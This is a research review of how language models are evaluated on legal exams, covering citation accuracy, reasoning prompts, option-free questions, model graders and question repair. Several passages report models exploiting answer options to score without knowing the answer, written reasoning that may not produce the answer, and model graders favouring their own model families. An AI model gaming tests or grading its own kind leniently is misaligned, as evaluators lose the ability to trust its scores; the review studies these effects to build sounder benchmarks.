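In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Hsien-Jyh Liao scored answers and legal authorities together on four-option questions from the 2022 and 2025 Taiwanese bar exams, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. Liao took the governing provision for each question from two commercial solution manuals and checked it against the official database of laws.

Four models answered every question five times each. The prompt called for step-by-step reasoning but not citations, which the models usually gave anyway. A response counted as citing the governing provision if at least one of its citations matched that provision. The table gives the percentage of responses with each result.

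| Model | Correct, cited it | Correct, missed it | Wrong, cited it | Wrong, missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criminal law** | | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |
| **Civil law** | | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.2 | 63.1 | 2.7 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 40.5 | 5.6 | 51.9 |
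| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 41.1 | 33.6 | 12.1 | 13.2 |

In criminal law, 24.0% to 42.4% of responses were correct but did not cite the governing provision, and 15.2% to 21.7% were wrong but did cite it. In civil law, 32.7% to 63.1% were correct without citing the provision, and 2.7% to 12.1% were wrong but cited it. The five responses to each question are not independent, so these percentages rest on only about 120 questions per subject.

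In criminal law, no model cited the governing provision much more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Gemma cited it in 34% of its correct responses and 42% of its wrong ones, Llama in 40% of both, GPT-4o-mini in 39% and 36%, and Qwen in 65% and 67%. If the models had reached their answers through the provision, they should have cited it more often when they were right. However, the mix of questions could be hiding a connection between citing the provision and answering correctly. A theft question may have an obvious governing article but a difficult answer, while a question on an obscure article may be easy to answer by elimination.

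Correct answers that miss the provision also include lucky guesses. GPT-4o-mini answered 37.1% of the civil-law questions correctly, and on 32.7% of all questions it was correct but missed the provision. By the usual guessing formula, it knew 16% of the answers and guessed another 21% correctly, so luck could account for most of that 32.7%. Gemma answered 71.3% correctly and missed the provision on 63.1% of all questions despite being correct, and guessing would explain fewer than 10 of those 63.1 points.

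### Missing citations and wrong ones

A response can miss the governing provision by citing nothing or by citing only other provisions. The second error is more dangerous because it makes the answer look supported. Among correct responses, it was also more common for every model in both subjects. In criminal law, 2.2% to 15.3% of all responses were correct with no citation, and 18.0% to 27.1% were correct but cited only other provisions. In civil law, the corresponding figures were 1.5% to 22.1% and 28.0% to 41.0%.

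When Gemma answered civil-law questions correctly but did not cite the governing article, 42% of the articles it cited were numbered within 50 of it. Codes group articles by subject, so Gemma may often have identified the right topic but not the right article.

The answer to one question depended on Article 1146 of the Civil Code, which lets an heir reclaim an inheritance. Gemma chose the correct option all five times but never cited that article. Most of its 15 citations were to Articles 1101 to 1130, which deal mainly with guardianship and households. Seven of the ten pairs of responses had no cited article in common. If Gemma had relied on a particular article, it would probably have cited the same one each time.

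When a model gives the wrong answer but cites the right provision, it may have found the law but failed to apply it. *LEGO* (2026) sorts wrong answers to closed legal questions by the first reasoning step that made the error unrecoverable. Some models had the right provision but drew the wrong consequence from it or matched the facts to the wrong element. About 5% of the errors were inconsistencies, such as explaining one interpretation but choosing an option based on another.

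Experts' comments on written answers also suggest that finding the law and applying it are separate skills. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts criticised missing or incorrect statutes in 11 of 32 answers, compared with 6 of 36 when the prompt included the right statutes. But they criticised weak application of the law to the facts in 10 answers in each group.

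### Allowing the model to leave out the article number

Liao then added a sentence to the civil-law prompt allowing the models to reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its number.

| Model | Accuracy: before | After | Cited an article: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.5 | 42.5 | 79.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.1 | 38.0 | 89.7 | 4.9 |
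| Qwen3.6 Flash | 74.7 | 72.4 | 96.4 | 57.3 |

Three models nearly stopped citing articles of law, but their accuracy changed by less than one point, so citing an article had evidently done almost nothing to help them choose an option.

These three models may still have used the law when they gave no article number. About 86% of those responses referred to it in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". A lawyer can also know that an heir may reclaim an inheritance without remembering that the rule is in Article 1146.

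In a separate test, Liao removed the answer options and asked the models for up to three governing provisions. GPT-4o-mini named the right one for 6.8% of the civil-law questions. It also answered that it was unsure of the text of every civil-law article Liao asked it to recite, although it had cited articles in nearly 90% of its original responses. Qwen named the right provision for 42.4% of the questions. On those questions, 23.3% of its correct answers in the main test did not cite the right provision, compared with 64.1% on the other questions. Some of the missing citations therefore reflect gaps in knowledge of the code.

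Giving a model sources to cite can also leave its accuracy almost unchanged. In *L-MARS* (2025), GPT-4o-mini answered 55.2% of 594 American bar questions correctly on its own, 55.9% with one web search service and 54.4% with another. The researchers therefore checked separately whether the cited sources supported its claims.

### What a mismatch can and cannot show

A model may cite a sound authority that is not in the answer key. The phrase "principal place of business" comes from the federal statute on diversity jurisdiction, which *Hertz* interprets. An answer of California that cited the statute would be legally respectable, but it would count as a miss if the key listed only *Hertz*.

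Closed questions make this problem worse. Liao's key lists the provision that most directly supports the correct option, but a test-taker can also find that option by ruling out the other three. A careful lawyer might cite a different article against each wrong option and never mention the governing one. A test-taker who eliminates options because they sound implausible needs no citation. Liao acknowledges both problems and thinks the mismatch may be smaller on open-ended tasks. Lawyers could read a sample of the correct responses that missed the provision to see how many cited a sound alternative.

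Even a matching citation does not prove that the model used the provision. The model may have chosen California by association and then added *Hertz* because lawyers usually cite it on that issue. *RFEval* (2026) tests the link between reasoning and answer by planting flawed reasoning, such as a legal argument that uses the wrong test or overlooks a critical fact, and checking whether the model's answer follows from the reasoning it then gives. If a model neither corrects the flaw nor changes its answer, its written reasoning probably did not produce the answer.

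### Do stronger models cite the right law?

Liao chose models that people might deploy rather than the strongest ones. Nobody seems to have published the same joint scores for the leading models of late 2026, so the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

In *TW-LegalBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 81.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When it predicted the outcome of criminal cases, only 5.7% of its statute citations were right, and 24.1% were to provisions that do not exist. GPT-5 scored 76.7% on the questions and 2.6% on the citations. The gap exaggerates how often the models would miss the law behind a multiple-choice answer, because the tasks differ and the citation test covered paragraphs and items within articles.

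Newer models are much less likely to invent law. In *NitiBench+*, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai law from memory and invented none of them. But a real section can still be the wrong one. When models from leading companies cited law from memory, their citations scored between 0.26 and 0.60 for agreement with the courts' citations, where 1 is a perfect match. Extra citations also lower the score, though some of them may be relevant.

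The quality of an answer depended only partly on its citations. When models could search the law, the match between their citations and the court's explained 13% of the differences in score among a single model's answers. When they received the court's sections in the prompt, it explained 5%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the graders gave credit for correct citations. The results suggest that newer models can also cite the right law without reasoning well, or reason well without citing it, although the questions required written answers.

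*GPBam* (2026), however, compared 32 models on 81 German public-law exam cases and found that those that could recite statutes better also wrote much better essays. Statute recall and case reasoning were similarly linked in CLaw. A citation score can therefore help rank models even if it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

Researchers could replicate Liao's study on closed questions using an existing exam. Each of the 305 closed questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* has a documented legal basis, and the 15 models were prompted to base their answers on the applicable source. Researchers could compare any sources the models cited with the documented ones. In the free-text part of the same paper, only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct.

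### What a gain from step-by-step reasoning means

Liao also had the four models answer with only a letter. One might expect reasoning to raise accuracy on questions that require applying a rule but make little difference on those that require only recall.

| Model | Criminal: letter only | With reasoning | Civil: letter only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.7 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.3 |
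| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8 | 46.0 | 41.9 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.5 | 44.5 | 35.3 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 68.8 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 74.7 |

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which step-by-step prompts helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and did little for questions of knowledge. This gives some support to the expectation that such prompts help more with reasoning than with recall. But it is risky to infer which of the two a question requires from whether the prompts improve a model's answers.

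A large drop like Llama's may come from answer formatting. In *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?*, Vaddi (2026) tested nine small or inexpensive models. Step-by-step prompts raised their average accuracy from 57.0% to 65.5% on judging whether a contract clause supports a statement, but lowered it from 53.7% to 37.7% on CaseHOLD. Vaddi suspects that long explanations disrupted the models' choice of answer. Unreadable answers were also counted as wrong. Liao likewise kept malformed answers in the totals, so Llama may have lost marks in the same way.

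Reasoning can also improve recall. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, asked models mostly simple factual questions that don't require step-by-step reasoning. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated many times. Compared with no reasoning, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model recalled related facts before answering. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

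A model that writes down what it knows about inheritance could likewise remember a time limit it would otherwise have missed. The gains from reasoning on the Japanese true/false items and the Ukrainian judicial questions may therefore come partly from better recall of doctrine. The effect varies widely between models. Across 30 pairs in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), reasoning changed factual accuracy by −11.0 to +17.3 points, averaging +2.3. The researchers attribute the losses largely to models declining to answer more often.

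A small gain from switching on a model's reasoning does not show that a question needs little reasoning either. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, an admission test that requires no legal knowledge, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 95.5% to 98.8% and Claude's from 95.4% to 97.9%. These gains look small only because the scores were already high. Reasoning removed about three quarters of GPT-5's errors and over half of Claude's. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy at applying the rules for formatting legal citations only from 42.2% to 47.5%, although the model had far more room to improve.

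The letter-only score may not be a true baseline, because a model can reason before it gives the letter. When Ku told GPT-5 to output only a letter but left its reasoning on, the model scored 98.6%, almost the same as with an ordinary prompt. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) finds that models can keep reasoning even when told not to.

Comparing reasoning models with other models is no more reliable, because the two groups differ in many other ways. On the Colombian closed questions, two reasoning models averaged 70.2% and the general-purpose models averaged 75.2%. The researchers suggest that legal knowledge matters more than extra reasoning on these questions, but they call the comparison exploratory. On LEXam's 16-option questions, however, reasoning models scored highest.

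A better test would switch reasoning on and off, both with and without the governing law in the prompt. If reasoning added ten points without the law but none with it, it was probably helping the model recall the rule. If it added ten points either way, it was probably helping with the facts or the application. Liao has already identified the governing provision for all 238 Taiwanese questions, so this test could use them.

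## Removing the options and asking for written answers

Researchers can delete the answer options and ask the same question again to find out how much a model gains from having them. This is also closer to legal practice, where clients don't supply a list of possible answers. Deleting the options sometimes makes little difference. The facts of the BusinessMart question mention only three states, so a model that has to name a state still chooses from nearly the same list. The Lisbon question about Benedita, who married to escape death threats, becomes much harder because the model has to come up with "moral coercion" as a ground for annulment on its own.

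### The same questions with and without options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, made this comparison with 15 benchmarks and 27 models, from small open-weight ones to OpenAI's o3. They varied what they showed each model and when it could reason.

| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Options first | The model sees the question and the options, reasons, and picks an option. |
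| No options | The model sees only the question, reasons, and writes an answer. |
| Options last | The model sees only the question and reasons. It then sees the options and picks one. |
| Options only | The model sees the options without the question, reasons, and picks one. |
| Key sometimes missing | "No other option is correct" replaces one option in each question. In a four-option test, it replaces the key a quarter of the time. |

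When the options came first, nearly all the reasoning models got more than 90% right. Raman and colleagues report that every model above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher this way than with no options, and that the gap was even larger for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 is an exception, because it got 77.3% right without options and so could have gained at most 23 points from them.

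Some of any gain is luck, because a test-taker with no idea can still guess an option. To remove it, they calculate

*E* = (*A*₁ − 1/*k*) − *A*₀ × (*k* − 1)/*k*

where *A*₁ is accuracy with the options first, *A*₀ is accuracy with no options and *k* is the number of options. Suppose a model gets 60% without options. If it guessed blindly whenever it did not know, four options would lift it to 70%. If it actually gets 92%, *E* is 0.22, or 22 extra correct answers per 100 questions. For o3, guessing would lift 77.3% to 83.0%, so its *E* cannot exceed 0.17.

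Reasoning models generally gained the most from seeing the options first. Among them, size did not predict the gain, and several of the largest gains were in models with fewer than 14 billion parameters. This is partly because small and large reasoning models scored almost the same when they saw the options first, while the larger ones did better without them. A buyer who saw only the multiple-choice scores could wrongly conclude that a small model is as good as a much larger one.

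Raman and colleagues found that in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, the model had worked out a slightly wrong answer and then picked the nearest option. Some of the help came from the options alone. Qwen3 32B beat chance by 13 points without seeing the question, and even the weakest reasoning model did better on this test than the best non-reasoning model. When "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options, most models' scores fell by 2 to 15 points. Harder distractors did not reliably stop models from exploiting the options. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, reasoning models still gained more from the options alone than other models did on the original.

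The options-last condition gave a better estimate of free-text performance, provided the model had already reached an answer and picked a letter without reasoning again. Most reasoning models cannot do this because they start reasoning again when the options appear. Qwen3 can switch off its reasoning when picking the letter, and by this measure it gained more from seeing the options early than any non-reasoning model did.

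*E* measures how much the options help, however the model uses them, so "exploitation" is a harsh name for it. Working from options can be legitimate, as when a judge tests each party's proposed outcome against the facts. Options also show what kind of answer the examiner wants. Without them, a model asked for BusinessMart's principal place of business might write "its headquarters", which is right in law but would fail a check for the word "California".

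A script marked the free-text answers. Raman and colleagues first ran it on the official answers and dropped any question whose answer it could not grade. The script therefore accepts the official wording, but it could still reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Some of the 30 to 40 points could therefore come from marking errors, especially on questions with answers in words rather than numbers.

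None of the 15 benchmarks is devoted to law. MMLU includes law questions, but their results are not reported separately, and the filtering removed many questions of the kind lawyers ask. One example is whether a state court should use federal or state law to decide the effect of a judgment, where each option pairs an answer with a reason. The script could not mark written reasons, so such questions were left out of the comparison. The gap therefore comes mostly from subjects with short answers and should not be applied directly to a bar exam.

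The summary for the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a misleading guide to the model's actual mistake. For example, a model that picks "Texas" for BusinessMart may not have been misled by the sales figures.

### Open questions from the Zurich exams

Law exams provide a less controlled comparison, but they test real legal writing. Zurich professors set LEXam's open questions between 2016 and 2023 and supplied reference answers. Fan and colleagues tested 35 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on 2,541 of these questions. Three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) graded each response against the professor's answer, and Fan and colleagues used the lowest of the three grades.

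In one question, A and B live in Switzerland and C lives in France. Their contract sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A. Does Switzerland's Private International Law Act govern whether the arbitration clause is valid?

According to the professor's answer, the relevant chapter of the Act applies only if the arbitration has its seat in Switzerland and at least one party lives outside Switzerland. The arbitration clause doesn't name a particular place in Switzerland, which might make it invalid. C lives abroad but has no part in this dispute, and the Swiss Federal Tribunal counts only the parties to the proceedings. The Act therefore does not apply under the Tribunal's view, though other lawyers dispute that view. Fan and colleagues print one model's response, which relied on a different article, concluded that the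 Act applies, and received 0.2 out of 1.

A true/false version of this question would give full marks to a model that answered "no" for a bad reason. The written version gives credit for identifying the uncertain seat and the dispute over which parties count, and for explaining what follows from each.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had the highest written score, 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 62.9. GPT-5 also came first on the four-option questions, with 62.65%. Its higher written score does not show that it is better at writing answers than at choosing them, because the two sets of questions are different and are scored differently. A written answer can earn partial credit, while on most closed questions in LEXam, a model earns no credit unless it judges several statements correctly.

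Models did better in public law than in private law on the open questions, but worse on the 16-option questions. This is probably because the mix of courses differs. Tax law makes up much of the closed public-law material, while the open questions also cover subjects such as legal philosophy and the history of church law.

Fan and colleagues also found that models often answered the wrong question. When asked whether the Act applied, some instead explained which country's law governed the clause. Providing answer options largely prevents this error, because none of the options would fit the wrong question.

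### Taiwanese essays and human candidates

*TW-LegalBench* has the best human comparison. Its 117 essay questions come from the second stage of Taiwan's exams for lawyers, judges and prosecutors from 2020 to 2024, and the examiners published the points they expected candidates to make. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 13 models' essays against those points, marking each point as correct, partly correct, wrong or missing. These 13 models also answered the multiple-choice questions.

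The table gives the multiple-choice score and then the share of the 580 expected points in each category, all in per cent.

| Model | Released | Multiple-choice | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81.0 | 28 | 30 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 76.7 | 29 | 32 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 73.9 | 28 | 34 | 7 | 32 |
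| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 69.1 | 20 | 35 | 15 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 66.2 | 9 | 37 | 16 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 60.5 | 4 | 29 | 23 | 44 |

GPT-5 left out nearly a third of the points but got few wrong. This would be consistent with models being better at resolving issues than at spotting them, a skill that multiple-choice questions seldom require. GPT-5 may also have identified some points but left them out as too obvious to state, and the marking scheme does not distinguish between the two kinds of omission.

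The 29% figure is less bad than it looks, because candidates can pass the lawyers' exam with about 350 of the 900 points for legal subjects, or 39%. Five of the models passed, and Qwen3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came close to the average of the successful candidates. None reached the pass mark on the exam for judges and prosecutors, which is scored out of 800. The top 3% of candidates on that exam scored over 100 points more than the best model.

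The closest human standard for the multiple-choice questions is the average admission cut-off, which suggests that candidates need roughly 70% to 80%, though the cut-offs also include other subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 scored within that range or just above it. Relative to human candidates, the strongest models did about equally well in both formats on the lawyers' exam, unlike GPT-4 on the American bar exam in 2023. Their raw scores were much lower on the essays mainly because Taiwanese essay marks are low for everyone.

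### A real committee grades three models

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) entered GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open-weight model, in the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates must already be qualified lawyers with five years' experience in the field. They answer 50 questions with three options each, then have two hours to write a judgment in a practical case. Each part is worth 100 points. The models took the exam under the same rules as human candidates, and the official examiners graded their answers.

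All the models did satisfactorily on the knowledge test, but none passed the written part. They invented facts or law, cited the wrong provisions and argued weakly. Karp and colleagues had built a system that could search Polish legal texts. They had tuned it on 250 questions and five cases from earlier exams, and the results had looked good. They cite a similar pattern from Brazil's bar exam, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but lawyers found their written work incomplete or procedurally defective.

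The study tested only three models, all from 2025, on a hard task, and the written part consists of a single case. A judgment also has to follow conventions that a legal memo does not, such as checking whether the appeal arrived in time. A model could therefore lose marks for not knowing how the Chamber sets out its decisions, even if it applied procurement law well. But the Chamber needs people who can write decisions in that form, and a test with three options could not have revealed that a model lacks this skill.

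### Do the two formats rank models the same way?

Marks on an essay and marks on a closed test are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other means little. Rankings are easier to compare. With *n* models, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two places. It is 1 if the order is identical and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

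The 13 models in *TW-LegalBench* rank in nearly the same order by multiple-choice score as by number of fully correct essay points (ρ = 0.94). The multiple-choice test separated strong models from weak ones about as well as the essays did, and it required far less grading. But the models range from small ones released in early 2024 to some of the best of late 2025, and almost any reasonable test would put them in roughly the right order.

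Multiple-choice scores were much less useful for comparing similar models. GPT-4o was less than three percentage points behind Qwen3 235B on the multiple-choice questions but got fewer than half as many essay points fully right. GPT-OSS 120B scored 56.0% on multiple choice, below Llama 3.1 405B, but got 53 essay points fully right, compared with Llama's 21.

Which model ranks first also depends on how the essay marks are added up. GPT-5 made more fully correct points than any other model, with 166 to Qwen3's 115. But when the researchers converted the grades into exam marks for 2021 to 2024, Qwen3 came first in both exams. The two rankings can differ because some points are worth more than others, partly correct points earn 30% to 70% of the marks, and the conversion leaves out 2020. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which led the multiple-choice test by over four points, did not come first by either method.

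In LEXam, 12 models have both a written score and a score on the 16-option questions. The rank correlation between the two scores is lower, at 0.71. These six models show where the two rankings agree and where they differ.

| Model | Written score | Place | 16-option accuracy | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 60 | 1 | 41 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 52 | 3 | 30 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41 | 4 | 15 | 9 |
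| Qwen3 32B | 40 | 6 | 30 | 3 |
| Apertus 70B | 35 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| GPT-5 nano | 27 | 10 | 29 | 5 |

Gemma and Qwen3 32B wrote about equally well by this measure, but Qwen3 was right twice as often on the closed questions. Unlike Gemma, Qwen3 reasons at length, which probably helps most when a model has to check several statements and find the one matching combination.

GPT-5 nano's low written score may instead be due to a token limit. Fan and colleagues limited reasoning models to 8,192 tokens for their reasoning and answer together, so a model that reasoned too long could have too few tokens left for the essay. A similar problem may explain why Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.4 on the open questions, 12 points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

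On the closed questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 28% with four options and 26% with sixteen, while guessing would earn 25% and 6%. A model that does so much better than chance with sixteen options should not be close to guessing with four. It probably lost marks on the four-option test because of something like the format of its answers. Researchers have to rule out such faults before concluding that a model can write about law but not choose the right option, or the reverse.

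The Colombian benchmark from October 2026 tests newer models, but the results for its top two provide little evidence about ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 14 more of the 305 closed questions correctly than GPT-5.4, and the two were practically level in free text.

### What else goes into an essay mark

Essays reward recall as well as reasoning. Fan and colleagues told the models always to cite the exact paragraph or letter of a provision, and told the graders to expect the same precision. A response that applied the right rule without giving its number would lose marks, just as Liao's Taiwanese models lost credit for failing to name Article 1146.

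The experts who graded Japanese bar essays assessed citing the law separately from applying it, so they could see that giving the model the statutes improved its citations but not its application. A single mark for the whole essay would have risen, and a reader could easily have mistaken the rise for better reasoning.

An essay mark also depends on how well a model can keep writing. Llama-Taiwan 8B answered 44.9% of the multiple-choice questions in *TW-LegalBench* correctly, slightly ahead of another small model, Breeze 7B. In the essays, it often repeated itself so much that it said almost nothing, and it lost 470 of the 580 points, while Breeze lost 278. This repetition, which the multiple-choice answers had not revealed, is a serious defect in an assistant but has nothing to do with law.

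An answer's length can raise or lower its mark. Karp and colleagues cite surveys in which model graders favoured wordy answers. LEXam, however, instructed its model graders to generally deduct marks for material that was not in the professor's answer, unless they were certain that it was correct and relevant. The human experts who later checked the grading were told not to penalise extra material that was legally sound, so a thorough answer that raised a good argument the professor had not thought of might do better with them.

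### Whether models can grade legal answers

Language models assigned nearly all the written scores above, so it matters whether those scores can be trusted. Fan and colleagues had three Swiss lawyers, each with or working towards a doctorate, score the same 50 responses from 0 to 10. Even with a model answer to refer to, the lawyers did not agree closely. Their scores differed by almost two points on average, and the correlation between pairs averaged 0.70.

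Fan and colleagues then set each lawyer aside in turn and checked whether the model graders' scores or that lawyer's were closer to the other two lawyers' scores. The model graders' scores were closer in 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 comparisons for each lawyer. By this standard, the model graders predicted the other lawyers' scores better than any one of the three lawyers did.

The standard is low, though. A grader who gave every response 3 out of 10 without reading it would have won 51% of the same comparisons. That would not have passed, since the test requires a statistically clear lead, and the model graders won far more, at 71%. But a grader can come close to the average expert partly by knowing that most responses are mediocre. The scores of the four models examined separately, including GPT-4o, correlated strongly with the lawyers' average, which is better evidence that model graders can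 tell good responses from bad ones.

The choice of grader also matters. On their own, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B did not pass against any of the three lawyers, and GPT-4o passed against two. Combining them and taking the lowest grade worked better, probably because single models tend to grade too high. Fan and colleagues tried 12 graders and combinations on the same 50 responses, so the grader they chose may do a little worse on new responses.

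Taking the lowest grade also limits favouritism. Qwen3-32B gave its own answers higher grades than the other graders did, and both it and GPT-4o favoured models from their own families. If GPT-4o grades GPT-5 too generously, the final grade is too high only if the other two graders are also too generous. *TW-LegalBench* averaged its two graders' scores, so half of any favouritism by one grader remains. Both graders were also candidates, but Qwen3 still came first in the exam totals.

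In the Polish study, the model graders' assessments of the written judgments often differed from the official committee's, and Karp and colleagues conclude that models cannot yet replace independent examiners. They argue that a grader in law must be right every time, not just on average.

The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different uses of a grader. Suppose a grader's errors are random and typically about two points out of ten. Over 2,541 answers they would largely cancel, leaving the average wrong by only about 0.04 points, which would be tolerable for comparing models on LEXam. On a single Polish judgment, the error would still typically be about two points, which could easily turn a fail into a pass.

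The main weakness of the Taiwanese comparison with human candidates is that grading errors in the same direction do not cancel, however many essays there are. *TW-LegalBench* supports its method by citing work in which model and expert grades for legal essays correlated at 0.78 to 0.93, but adding the same bonus to every essay's grade would not change the correlation. If the model graders' scores were higher than those of Taiwan's examiners by 5% of the available marks, each model would gain 45 points on the lawyers' exam. The order of the models would stay the same, but some of the five that passed might have failed under Taiwan's examiners.

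## Writing and repairing questions so that the question matters

When a model can answer an exam question from its options alone, the obvious repairs are to delete the question or rewrite the options. Ovcharov tried both on the Ukrainian judicial exam, and neither brought models' scores to exactly guessing level. Reference-style options do prevent models from working out the answer from the options alone, but a model can still answer many such questions from memory. To test rule application, examiners have to write questions whose answers depend on the facts.

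### Filtering the Ukrainian questions

Ovcharov discarded every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly without the stem in at least five of eight tries. He kept 8,128 questions, about two thirds of the bank. Haiku scored 20.4% on these without the stem, which is below chance, so by Haiku's results the options no longer gave away the answers. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same questions when it saw only the options.

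Other models could also answer many of the filter's discarded questions without seeing the stem. On a sample of 200 discarded questions, 11 of the 12 other models scored between 51.8% and 78.9% without it. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which answers A almost every time.

Haiku scores low on the retained questions partly because the selection favours questions where it prefers a wrong option. This also puts models that share Haiku's preferences at a disadvantage. With Llama 3.1 8B excluded, the more often a model picked the same option as Haiku, the further its option-only accuracy tended to fall from the discarded questions to the retained ones. The correlation was 0.58, but 11 models are too few to establish much.

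Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that this means keeping fewer questions. Removing every question that GPT-5.6 got right in its one try would leave about 3,900, a third of the original bank. Some of the removed questions would be sound ones that GPT-5.6 had guessed correctly, and a stronger model might still find cues in the rest.

### Replacing the wrong options

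Invented distractors may be easy to spot because they don't sound like real law, so Ovcharov replaced them with the correct answers to other questions in the same field, matched for type and length. On 197 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8% when it saw only the options, but only from 79.2% to 74.6% when it also saw the question.

A score below chance is still a leak, because Sonnet's choice now helps to show which option is wrong. Ovcharov considers the new set as exploitable as the old one, since a test-taker could invert the model's choices. With four options, however, simple inversion gains little. Someone who avoided Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three would score

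(1 − 0.168) / 3 ≈ 0.277

The low score came from a bigger problem. Replacements that resembled the question also resembled one another, which left the key as the odd one out. A model that learned to pick the odd one out could score much higher than 27.7%. Choosing replacements that resembled the key reversed the pattern, and Ovcharov found no rule that brought the score to 25%.

He also had Sonnet write new distractors and a second model check that each was wrong. On 113 questions, when shown only the options, Sonnet scored 38.1% with its own distractors and 27.4% with the examiners' originals. Sonnet may recognise its own writing, but the margins of error overlap. Examiners can avoid the risk by writing distractors with a model from a family they don't plan to test.

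For their questions on missing Korean law, Jung and colleagues drew the wrong options from provisions that courts had cited in the same judgments as the right one. This should make the general topic a poor guide to the answer, because all the provisions come up in similar cases. Giving models the options without the question would show whether it worked.

### Options that point to statements

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) includes a question from LEXam, the Swiss benchmark, in which Dr. Genius estimates the value of a property in Lucerne for Katrina. The test-taker must decide which of two statements do not apply. According to statement i, a contract counts as simple agency only if it provides for payment. According to statement ii, estimating a property's value is an agreement on a measurable result that can be guaranteed.

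Options such as "i and ii" or "none of the statements" give a test-taker nothing to judge without the question stem. In LEXam's four-option set, the median option has 9 characters and the longest has 33, while the median in the Ukrainian bank is 42. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 therefore scored only 22.8% on LEXam without the stem, compared with 80.8% and 64.2% with it.

This format does nothing to prevent recall. Anyone who remembers whether Swiss law allows unpaid agency can judge statement i without reading about Dr. Genius. A model that has memorised the item can also recognise it, because the prompt contains the whole question.

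The format may not remove every cue either. The legal statements are now in the stem rather than the options, but their wording can still hint at whether they are true. In statement i, for example, payment is compulsory "in any case", the kind of absolute claim that is often false in an exam. The option-only test cannot detect this cue because it hides the statements. Researchers could instead hide only the facts about Dr. Genius and Katrina and leave the statements visible. If accuracy barely changed, that would suggest the model can answer without the facts.

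Examiners should also offer every combination of true and false, as in the 32-option version of the Swiss questions, to make elimination less useful.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

Examiners can make the facts matter by writing each question twice and changing one fact so that the answer changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) applied this idea to general language tests, and researchers who knew each test well made the small edits.

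The Ukrainian question about children under 14 could become such a pair. Marta is 13, and the test-taker must say which of these she may do on her own:

- i. use money deposited in a bank in her own name;
- ii. carry out small everyday transactions;
- iii. exercise property rights in her own protected creative work.

The answer is ii only. In the other version Marta is 15, and the answer is all three. A model that links children with "small everyday transactions" and ignores Marta's age will get only the first version right. If both versions offer all eight combinations, guessing gives a 1 in 64 chance of getting both right. Applying the rule is still easy, since it only requires comparing an age with a limit. A harder version could give Marta's date of birth and the dates of several transactions.

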